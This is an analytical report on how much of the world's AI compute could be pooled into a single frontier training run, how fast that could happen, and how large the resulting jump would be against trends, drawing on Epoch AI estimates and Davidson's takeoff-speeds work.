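Douillard and colleagues simulated this failure rate, which they chose as a demanding test. On 1.2 million chips, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that drops failed machines and continues. With eight groups, the figure was 88%. On 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% for conventional training and 86% with 16 groups.

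OpenAI's projected fleet would be about 2.8 million chips if each were equivalent to 2.5 H100e, which is just beyond the simulated range. Real chips may fail less often than the researchers assumed. But the tests ran on only about a thousand physical chips, and failures of networks, power or software across several sites could be worse than in the simulation.

### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the hardest part of a run to spread out. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is inference, because the model attempts each task many times. The chips that generate these attempts receive a recent copy of the model and send back text, without needing to exchange gradients.

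A batch of 200 million tokens takes up less than a gigabyte as text, while the gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. Each site still needs new parameters from time to time, but it can keep working with the old ones while they arrive. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copy of the model that generates attempts is often two to five steps out of date.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model further. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts, and a separate set of training nodes updated the parameters. The scattered machines used four times as much compute as the training nodes, partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that the model could learn nothing from. But for the larger INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a centralised cluster.

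If the four-to-one ratio held at much larger scale, a site with 1.1 million H100e could process attempts from 4.4 million H100e elsewhere. These 5.5 million H100e would be nearly 80% of OpenAI's projected fleet, and they could work on one model without exchanging gradients between sites.

The run's FLOP would grow by a smaller factor than its chip count. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its utilisation is low. If the 4.4 million redirected chips reached 10% utilisation (a figure invented for illustration) and the 1.1 million in the training site reached 40%, the whole run would use five times as many chips as the training site alone but perform only twice as many FLOP.

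How much this helps also depends on how much of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4, it said it had done reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which implies that reinforcement learning used roughly half of the compute. DeepSeek said that post-training for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Neither figure covers a flagship model of 2026, and two companies are too few to establish a typical share.

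A developer planning a sudden expansion could devote a larger share of the run to reinforcement learning, since it can continue training a model it has already pretrained. That would avoid the worst communication problems. But the developer would need enough difficult tasks with answers that a program can check, and ten times as many attempts might improve the model only slightly.

### Different kinds of chips

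Counting chips in H100e makes them look more interchangeable than they are. Conventional training works best on identical chips, because faster chips have to wait for slower ones at every step.

Douillard and colleagues tested a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs, split into eight groups. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and they added random differences of 10%. When the program waited for every group, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it moved on as soon as one group was ready, the chips did useful work all the time, but the model's average text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4% and its vision score from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short, adjustable wait kept the chips fully busy and raised the scores to 55.3% and 37.0%.

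The result is encouraging for a company with several generations of its own chips. It is weaker evidence about combining Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which run different software. In principle, chips of each type could form their own groups and exchange only parameters with the rest. But the developer would need a working version of its training program for every type and would have to check that small differences in arithmetic between types didn't harm the model.

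Anthropic may be the best prepared for this, because it already uses all three kinds of chip. We can't tell from that how many of its Trainium chips train models and how many serve customers. A government that pooled several companies' chips would have a harder task, because each developer has written its training software for its own machines.

Memory limits the use of small sites and older chips. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameters, gradients and optimiser state, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes. That would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory needed for calculations. A site with thousands of chips can easily hold such a model, but its chips also need fast links to one another, which a site that serves small models may not have.

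Older chips add overhead. A developer using A100s instead of H100s would need about three times as many chips for the same computing power, all of which would have to be connected and any of which could fail.

Manufacturers are also starting to design hardware specifically for inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an example and predicts more specialisation as AI agents spread. Chips like this can count as many H100e and still be poor at training if their memory is less suitable or the links between them are weaker.

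The H100e count can err in the other direction when chips are generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. His *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) applies the index to chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its peak computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

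The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 more. By this measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, matches eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the analysis. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, provided 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 but 50% of peak computing power.

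A developer with many Blackwell chips could therefore generate more attempts than its H100e total suggests, at least for long tasks like the index's workload. The advantage may be smaller in practice. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the index's estimate. The advantage also doesn't speed up the part of training that updates the parameters.

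### Limits that more chips don't remove

A run cannot keep adding chips indefinitely by giving each one less work. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan divides a batch of 1.1 billion tokens among 3.7 million GPUs, or about 300 tokens per GPU at each step. With so little work per step, chips spend a larger share of their time moving data. A larger batch would give each chip more work, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra tokens hardly improve the model update.

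Under the baseline assumptions in Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph's *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), utilisation starts to fall significantly once a three-month run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run beyond about 10³¹ FLOP is impossible even at low utilisation. The largest run of late 2026 is probably well below 10²⁸ FLOP. But a 100-day run on OpenAI's whole projected fleet would use 2.4 times that amount, and one on all the chips in the United States would use ten times that amount.

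The threshold depends on batch size and model shape. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers, would allow much larger runs. Bergsma and colleagues later found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, which supports using larger batches. As a rough check, the square-root rule gives about 95 million tokens per batch for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens.

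Epoch AI applies the same rule in its plan for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and finds that long-distance communication would add at most 5% to the training time. This addresses only part of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's concern, because Epoch AI assumes that developers have solved the coordination problems inside each data centre. It also assumes 30% utilisation, while the estimates for the pools assume 40%.

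The time each training step takes sets a separate limit on the size of a run. A model has to process its layers in order, and each step has to finish before the next can start. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Even a run on all the world's AI chips in late 2026 would fall short of that range by a factor of about 20.

Training data could matter sooner. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for every parameter. By that rule, a pretraining run on all of OpenAI's projected fleet would use about 280 trillion tokens, and one on all the chips in the United States about 580 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on just over 30 trillion. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can need even more data relative to their compute.

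Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, including images, video and audio. Even the low estimate would be enough for a single developer's run, if the developer had already collected and cleaned the data, but a national run might need more. A shortage would not stop the chips from running, because the developer could repeat data or generate more with existing models, but it could make the resulting model a smaller improvement.

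### The usable part of each pool

The usable fraction is the part of a pool that would remain after accounting for chips that can't join the run, time lost to waiting and failures, and the weaker learning of loosely connected sites. It is the product of three factors:

**usable fraction = chips able to join × working time × value of their work**

The last two compare the enlarged run with an ordinary run in one data centre at 40% utilisation. The table applies the formula to the pools of late 2026. It uses 85–95% for working time throughout, a judgement based on Google's simulations.

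| Pool | Chips (million H100e) | Able to join | Value of their work | Usable fraction | Usable chips (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 70–90% | 67–100% | 40–85% | 3–6 |
| Five leading developers | 15 | 50–80% | 50–95% | 20–70% | 3–11 |
| All chips in the United States | 29 | 30–70% | 40–90% | 10–60% | 3–17 |
| All chips in the world | 40 | 25–60% | 40–90% | 8–50% | 3–20 |

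The low values for the chips' work come from Epoch AI's estimate of DiLoCo's losses, applied to about eight sites for OpenAI, 30 for the five developers and 100 for the two largest pools. The high values assume that Google's results with eight groups hold at frontier scale and that the losses grow slowly as more groups are added. A developer with fast links between its sites could reach the high value without DiLoCo.

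The figures for chips able to join are less certain. OpenAI's fleet is mostly Nvidia hardware in large data centres, so few of its chips should be unsuitable. The low value for the five developers assumes that different manufacturers' chips can't work together, so it counts only the developers that rely mainly on Nvidia, which used a little over half of the five's compute at the end of 2025. The low value for the United States assumes that only Nvidia's chips in large sites can join, which are roughly half of Nvidia's 60% share.

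At the pessimistic end of each factor's range, each of the four pools yields about 3 million usable H100e, so taking over other companies' chips would add almost nothing to what one developer could use alone. The advantage of a larger pool depends on solving the problems of mixed hardware and many sites. At the middle of each range, OpenAI could use about 60% of its fleet, or 4 million H100e, and a national project could use about 30% of the chips in the United States, or 9 million.

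A run that was mostly reinforcement learning could use more of the chips, but each would perform fewer FLOP. The fractions also don't account for whether an owner would release its chips. Epoch AI addressed that question in 2024 when it assumed that a company could muster 10–40% of the available supply for one run. It supposed that the largest company would hold about a third of the capacity and devote up to 80% of it to training, so its range doesn't estimate how well the chips would work together.

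## How quickly the share could rise

If a leading developer decided to put its own chips on one training run, it could probably start the run within two to six months and finish it within five to nine months of the decision. A run on chips pooled from several companies would take longer, perhaps nine months to two years. Both timetables are rough because nobody has published an account of either kind of run. Without such a decision, the share would probably rise slowly, if at all, because developers have good commercial reasons to enlarge their runs gradually.

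### Davidson's argument

In his draft *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how fast the share could rise. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of paid cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that the latter would need 10,000 times as much training compute, after allowing for better algorithms.

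Some of that increase would come from new chips, faster chips and better algorithms, which all take time, but using a larger share of existing chips might not. A run that used a hundred times as many existing chips as the last one would achieve half the increase, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his findings, Davidson gave the whole transition about a 25% chance of taking less than a year, and said a growing share of the world's chips was central to those very fast cases.

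He started by estimating that one run could realistically use at most about 10% of the computation that the world's chips can perform in a year, for example by using 30% of the chips for four months. He called this "somewhat aggressive", though he expected strong economic reasons to combine compute for big runs.

Davidson took the size of the stock from an estimate by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, who spent about ten hours on it. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics cards could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year at full utilisation, and that adding slower processors such as those in phones brought the total to about 2 × 10²⁹. A tenth of those totals is 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run publicly described by July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest run could have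 grown 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Davidson warned that the stock estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

He expected this headroom to shrink. He guessed that by 2030 spending on the largest run would grow 400-fold, from about $10 million to $4 billion, while the stock would grow only fivefold. The share would therefore rise 80-fold, which he rounded to 2 orders of magnitude, leaving 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of headroom.

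How fast the share rises depends on what Davidson called "wake up", when governments, technology executives and militaries realize that AI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. He assumed they would then expand training runs as fast as they could. His precedent was 2012 to 2018, when the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. Adjusting for his guess at how much the world's stock of AI compute had grown, he concluded that the share had risen about tenfold every 18 months. He expected a slower rise after "wake up", about tenfold in two years, because it had become harder to spread a run efficiently over so many chips. But he could also imagine a hundredfold rise in one year, or only a tenfold rise in four.

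### What his growth rates mean

Davidson's report gives two central growth rates for the share, 75% in the summary of the relevant chapter and 110% in the detailed discussion. He doesn't explain the difference. Both rates compound continuously, so 110% means the share grows by a factor of e^1.1, or 3.0, in a year. An ordinary yearly increase of 110% would be a factor of 2.1.

The table converts Davidson's rates into yearly factors. The last column gives the time the largest run would take to go from 1–2% of the world's chips, its probable share in late 2026, to the 30% in his example.

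| Continuous rate | Growth in a year | Time to grow tenfold | Time from 1–2% to 30% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (his slow case) | 1.7-fold | 4.2 years | 4.9–6.2 years |
| 75% (chapter summary) | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 3.6–4.5 years |
| 110% (detailed discussion) | 3.0-fold | 2.1 years | 2.5–3.1 years |
| 150% (2012 to 2018) | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 1.8–2.3 years |
| 450% (his fast case) | 90-fold | 6 months | 7–9 months |

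The evidence behind these rates is thin, and Davidson described the chapter's numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The 2012–2018 precedent is especially weak because runs at the start of that period used a handful of gaming cards. A researcher could then multiply the share many times over by buying a few more, but a developer that already uses hundreds of thousands of chips has to take additional ones from other users.

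In Davidson's fast case, one big company doesn't take chips from others but makes a deal with Nvidia, or with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, to buy most of a year's output and use it for a run 100 times as large as any before. That would be harder now. Half of the 33 million H100e that manufacturers may add in 2026 would be only 21 to 45 times what the largest run probably uses. The buyer would also have to outbid companies that have already ordered those chips, and wait most of a year for delivery.

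He concluded that a sure way to prevent a sudden jump is to use up the headroom early, by enlarging training runs before AI becomes very capable. He didn't recommend this, partly because larger runs might cause the "wake up" and leave less time to prepare.

### Redoing the calculation

The stock of AI chips has grown enormously since Davidson wrote. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and at full utilisation these could perform

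**20 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year**

A tenth of that is about 125 times the compute xAI used for Grok 4. By this calculation, the headroom is 2.1 orders of magnitude, well below the 3 to 4 of 2022.

The figure is too high, though, partly because xAI trained Grok 4 in the first half of 2025, when far fewer chips existed. With the 9.6 million H100e running in mid-2025, a run at Davidson's ceiling would have been about 60 times as large as Grok 4. The calculation also compares the compute chips could deliver at full speed with the compute a run actually used. At 40% utilisation, the factor falls to 24, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

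The estimates also count different chips. Lohn counted graphics cards in gaming computers, and his higher estimate included phones, whereas the H100e figures cover only AI chips. This difference matters less than it seems for Davidson's lower estimate, because the world's AI chips in 2022, roughly 500,000 H100e, could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, close to Lohn's figure for graphics cards.

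The choice of training run matters much more. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, using about ten times PaLM's compute, but did not announce it that year. Counting only AI chips, the headroom over GPT-4 in 2022 was about 80-fold. By the same method, the headroom over Grok 4 in 2025 was about 60-fold.

| Case | Stock's work in a year (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Growth up to the 10% ceiling | Orders of magnitude |
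|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2022, against PaLM | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 to 10,000-fold | 3–4 |
| AI chips in 2022, against GPT-4 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 80-fold | 1.9 |
| Chips sold by end of 2025, against Grok 4 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 125-fold | 2.1 |
| Chips running in mid-2025, against Grok 4 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60-fold | 1.8 |
| The same at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24-fold | 1.4 |
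| Late 2026 at 40% utilisation | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1.3–2.7 × 10²⁷ | 19 to 39-fold | 1.3–1.6 |

The last row uses 40 million running H100e and the most likely range for the largest run. The resulting gap is within the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Davidson expected for 2030, four years early. But most of the gap's apparent fall since 2022 comes from replacing PaLM with GPT-4 and accounting for actual utilisation, not from any change in how developers use their chips.

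Davidson's ceiling also looks high for a single company. OpenAI may have about 17% of the world's running chips in late 2026, so it could not put 30% of the world's total on one run even if all its chips were suitable. A run that large would need chips from several companies.

Recent years partly test his idea that "wake up" would raise the share quickly. When he wrote, he estimated the AI chip market at about $20 billion a year. By 2026, yearly capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion, which looks a lot like the surge he had in mind. At his central rate, the largest run's share should have grown roughly tenfold every two years after that surge began, yet it seems to be about where it was in 2022. He could reply that full "wake up" is still to come, since he expected investment to keep climbing into the trillions, or that developers have done larger runs in secret. But spending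 has already risen greatly, and most of the chips it paid for were used for work other than the largest run.

### Developers' shares and runs' shares

The leading developers' share has clearly risen. AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Making more chips contributes a factor of about 1.65, and making better ones a factor of about 1.35. Dean thought the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, would limit production. The forecast also projects that the leading company's share of the stock will grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

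The 1.5 is not the growth of the largest run's share. The forecast also gives the fraction of the company's compute that goes to training, and multiplying that by the company's share of the world's compute gives training's share of the world's compute. The models in the table are fictional and come from the AI 2027 scenario.

| Model | Training period | Company's share of world compute | Part used for training | Training's share of world compute |
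|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

Even in a scenario about extremely fast AI progress, training's share of the world's chips only doubles before it falls again. It falls because the company moves compute to experiments, which take 6% of its total in 2026 and 35% by the end of 2027. Dean reasons that once AI systems do much of the research, it is limited by compute for testing ideas rather than by labour. This is a problem for Davidson's assumption, because a company that suddenly sees how valuable AI could become might decide that thousands of experiments are a better use of its chips than one enormous run.

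The forecast has been fairly accurate on chips so far. It predicted 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million. The share it predicted for the leading company was also close to OpenAI's actual share. It seems to have been less accurate on the size of the largest training run. In the forecast, Agent-1's training run uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and finishes in February 2026, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's, which used an eighth as much. This is probably partly because the forecast treats nearly all of a company's training compute as if it went to one model.

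Josh You of Epoch AI gave a similar illustration in May 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total only triples, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Josh You called this naive arithmetic, not a forecast, and pointed out that it can't continue for long, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow no faster than chip production. Continued fourfold growth after that would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

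His 80% covers everything two companies do, including serving customers. If each had half of that and used 5–11% of its chips for its largest run, as OpenAI might in late 2026, the run would use 2–4% of the world's total. A trend like this raises a run's share only a little, but a developer with 40% of the world's chips could suddenly decide to reach Davidson's 30% without anyone else's agreement.

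### Why growth has been gradual

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the general case for gradual change. He argued that a slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to build than the full version and usually almost as valuable, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. The same reasoning applies to training runs. If a run on 10% of the world's chips would earn its developer a fortune, a run on 5% should earn a large part of that, and some developer should already have done it. The share would then rise in many profitable steps, leaving no large jump for anyone to make.

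Christiano defended this view in an online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a much more abrupt change. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* dates the discussion to September 2021. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His slow takeoff was also quite fast by ordinary standards, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Davidson thinks Christiano made a good case that progress will be continuous, but adds that a continuous rise can be very steep.

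In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Epoch AI's director gives a more specific explanation for why training compute has grown so smoothly. Most of the growth comes from developers spending more, since AI hardware's performance for the same price improves by only about 35% a year. Developers could in principle have spent the money all at once, but Sevilla, citing an interview with Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, said they prefer to learn how to train at each size before going further, because an enormous run that fails wastes an enormous amount of money.

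Waiting also lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Sevilla estimated that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it five years later for about $700. Sevilla compared this with the sequencing of the human genome, where a project that started later with better technology caught up with one that had been going for years.

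In late 2026, a developer can gain a lot by waiting a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold, a run using the same share of that stock would have nearly eight times the effective compute a year later. A leading developer could gain a comparable amount by moving its research chips to the run, but waiting doesn't require it to give up customers or experiments. The experiments do have to continue, though, because many of the better algorithms come from them.

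Sevilla also considered a training run using a whole year's output of H100s, which was about a million chips at the time. In 100 days at peak speed, they could perform roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, several hundred times the compute used to train GPT-4. He thought it quite unlikely that anyone would ever put the entire stock on one run, because companies compete for chips, want runs of their own and need chips to serve users.

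### When a jump becomes more likely

These arguments assume that people notice the value of a larger run as that value grows, and that they are trying to make money. A sudden change in developers' beliefs would undermine the first assumption. For example, if experiments showed that a model ten times larger could do most of an AI researcher's job, the developer would have had no earlier reason to take the intermediate steps. Christiano's argument also depends on many competitors looking for the next profitable step, but only about five companies have enough chips to take one at this scale.

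Beliefs about AI have changed suddenly before. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion, and soon afterwards it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 to serve its customers. Companies acquired chips quickly in both cases, but the largest training run's share of AI compute doesn't seem to have jumped. When existing models suddenly become more valuable, developers need more chips to run them. They would move chips from that work to training a larger model only if they came to expect much more from it than from the models they already sell.

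Rivalry weakens the argument for waiting. Waiting a year for an eightfold gain is worth little to a developer that expects a competitor to reach a decisive capability in six months. Rivalry may also make a jump less attractive, because a company that withdraws from the market for 100 days loses its customers to that competitor. It makes a jump likely only if the developer cares more about being first than about revenue.

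A government comes closest to that position. It doesn't need to earn back the cost of a run, and in a war it might care a great deal about a lead of a few months. It is also the only actor that could force competing companies to give up their chips. Christiano's reasoning applies much less to a government, since there is no market in which someone would already have taken the smaller steps. A state project faces legal and practical obstacles that make it slower than a company's.

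### A timetable

A developer or government that decides to redirect chips has to secure them, clear them of other work, prepare the software and test it before the run can begin. The durations in the table are judgements, and the evidence for them is below.

| Step | One developer's own chips | Chips pooled from several owners |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1–2 weeks | 1–6 months |
| Contracts or legal orders | None | 1–3 months |
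| Clearing other work | 1–12 weeks | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Software | 2–12 weeks | 3–12 months |
| Trial runs | 4–12 weeks | 2–4 months |
| The run | about 14 weeks | about 14 weeks |
| Total, with overlaps | 5–9 months | 9 months to 2 years |

The totals assume that lawyers and managers secure and clear the chips while engineers work on the software and trials.

A chief executive could decide almost at once to move research chips, but there is no published evidence on how long a board would take to approve something larger. A government would probably need months to decide unless it was reacting to an emergency, and a plan that required a new law could take longer than the time given in the table.

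The best evidence of how quickly contracts can transfer compute is Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, which SpaceX agreed to hand over within the month. That deal involved one site and one willing owner, while a pool of several million chips would involve many owners, some of them direct competitors.

Moving chips from other work to a training run can take just hours, since DeepSeek moves machines between customers and research every night. Training programs save their progress regularly, so a developer can stop experiments without losing much. Taking back chips rented to customers is slower. If cloud contracts typically have notice periods like the 90 days in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, the owner would have to wait three months or break the contract.

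**Software.** A developer that already trains across several sites might only need to adapt its training software to run on more of them. Google's small-scale experiments suggest that extra chips can join a run quickly once the software supports it. Adapting the software to a mix of chip types would take much more work. Davidson said he did not know how long it would take to solve the general problem of spreading a run over many more chips. The table's upper limit of a year is a guess.

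**Trial runs.** Three trials using 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final run's compute would take about 11 days in total on the same chips. Finding out why a trial went wrong, fixing the problem and trying again takes longer than the computing. Developers don't publish how long this takes, but OpenAI had delays with GPT-4.5 at a much smaller scale. A developer in a hurry could skip some trials, at a higher risk of losing the whole run.

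Sevilla said a typical training run lasted 100 days, up from about a month seven years earlier. He expected runs to become two or three times as long, which would add months to the timetable. A shorter run would produce a model sooner but would do less computation on the same chips.

For a developer using its own chips, the slowest step is probably the training run itself. A developer that planned ahead could finish the software and most of the trials before telling anyone to stop other work, but planning can't shorten the run. For a pool of mixed chips, the slowest step is likely to be the software, unless the owners' legal disputes take even longer.

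The share of chips rises as soon as the run starts. If OpenAI used the 4 million H100e that could probably work well together in late 2026, the largest run's share would go from 1–2% to about 10% in a single step, two to six months after the decision. That is much faster than Davidson's central guess of tenfold in two years, and about as fast as his most extreme one. But it could happen only once, because another tenfold rise would take every chip in the world.

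Outsiders might not notice such a run at first. Epoch AI dates models by their release because developers rarely say when training began, and Sevilla thought that unreleased models could be two to four times as large as the public ones. A developer that moved only its research chips to the run could keep serving customers as usual, and the run might stay secret until it was over. Users would notice on the first day if the developer also moved the chips that serve them.

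## How large the jump would be against the trend

A leading developer that moved its own chips to one training run would probably put the largest run one to one and a half years ahead of the trend. A national project using every suitable chip in the United States might put it up to two years ahead. These leads are short because training compute already grows about fivefold a year. The jump could still matter a great deal, because a single developer or state would gain a year of growth within months.

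### Jumps in years

To convert a jump into years, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of yearly growth:

**years = log(size of jump) / log(yearly growth)**

At fivefold growth, a tenfold jump is worth log 10 / log 5, or 1.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for slower trends.

| Jump | At 5× a year | At 3.6× a year | At 3× a year | At 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 0.9 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
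| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 40-fold | 2.3 years | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The rows range from half of OpenAI's fleet to all the chips in the world, and the larger jumps assume that every chip is usable. OpenAI could probably use 4 million H100e well, which would make the jump 5- to 11-fold, equal to 1.0 to 1.5 years of growth at the trend of fivefold per year. A national project could probably use 9 million well, which would make the jump 12- to 24-fold, or 1.5 to 2.0 years of growth.

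Even these figures may be too high. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, well above the 1.1 million that Epoch AI had expected there in July. If the largest run has grown along with the site, OpenAI's jump falls to between 4- and 8-fold, or 0.8 to 1.3 years of trend growth.

An estimate based on construction plans gives a similar result without assuming a growth rate. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, nearly as many as OpenAI could use well now. If OpenAI had decided in November 2026 to redirect its chips to a training run, it could have started the run between January and May 2027, 8 to 12 months before Meta could start one of about the same size at Hyperion.

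### Which trend to use

The fivefold annual growth rate is based on many models, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At those rates, a tenfold jump equals 1.3 to 1.7 years of growth. But the compute used by the largest run grew only about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and at that rate the same jump equals about 2.1 years of growth.

Growth may also slow. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

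Lead times are another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months, a very large data centre takes one to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Redirecting existing chips avoids these waits, so as ordinary growth slows, a jump of the same size would equal more years of growth.

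How far ahead of the trend a training run would be depends on the growth rate assumed. Berg and Ho say that a national project's run 500 times the size of Grok 3 by the end of 2027 would be about two years ahead of schedule. They assume fourfold growth a year, at which a 500-fold increase takes 4.5 years, and the deadline was 2.5 years away when they made their estimate. At fivefold growth, the increase takes 3.9 years, so the run would be only 1.4 years ahead.

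### Whether it would count as a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures sudden progress in years. In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it calculates how many years the progress since the last data point would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

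AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100 years. Ten years of progress is a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, at fivefold annual growth, and about 59,000 at threefold annual growth. Reallocating existing chips could make the largest run at most 50 to 100 times larger, which is far below the threshold for a moderate discontinuity at either rate.

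AI Impacts has also used a lower threshold. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts a jump in computer chess worth a little over five years of progress as a discontinuity. Five years of fivefold annual growth is a factor of about 3,000, which is also out of reach. Five years of 2.5-fold annual growth is a factor of about 98, so a run on all the world's chips might just qualify.

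The jump looks even smaller after accounting for the time since Grok 4. A 100-day run on 4 million H100e would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 28 times Grok 4's total, which is 2.1 years of growth at fivefold a year. If the run finished in mid-2027, two years after Grok 4, the largest reallocation in history would put training compute almost exactly back on trend, based only on publicly known runs.

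The verdict changes if the metric is the largest run's share of the world's chips. That share rose only from about 1.2% to 1.5% between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or 8% a year. At that rate a tenfold rise would take about 30 years, so a sudden one would count as a moderate discontinuity. It wouldn't meet AI Impacts' definition of a robust discontinuity, which is a clear break from a well-established trend, because the share depends on three uncertain estimates and had risen more than tenfold just before GPT-4.

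### Whether a small number of years means a small effect

The historical jumps that were the most years ahead of trend mostly interrupted slow growth. AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size, and nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. A tenfold jump equals 231 years of growth for a quantity that grows 1% a year, but only 1.4 years for training compute, because training compute grows so quickly.

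The work of testing a model, writing rules for it and protecting against its misuse doesn't speed up when training compute grows faster. The people doing this work are already short of time at fivefold growth, and a jump would take away another year.

An advance can fall well short of the threshold and still have enormous consequences. AlexNet set off the modern boom in deep learning, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in its error rate, compared with the previous two years of the same competition.

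Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons to care how quickly AI improves, and most apply to a jump. Faster progress leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the danger itself. Researchers have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do serious harm, and Davidson thinks safety work is most useful during that period. Fewer competitors have time to catch up, so power is more likely to end up with one developer.

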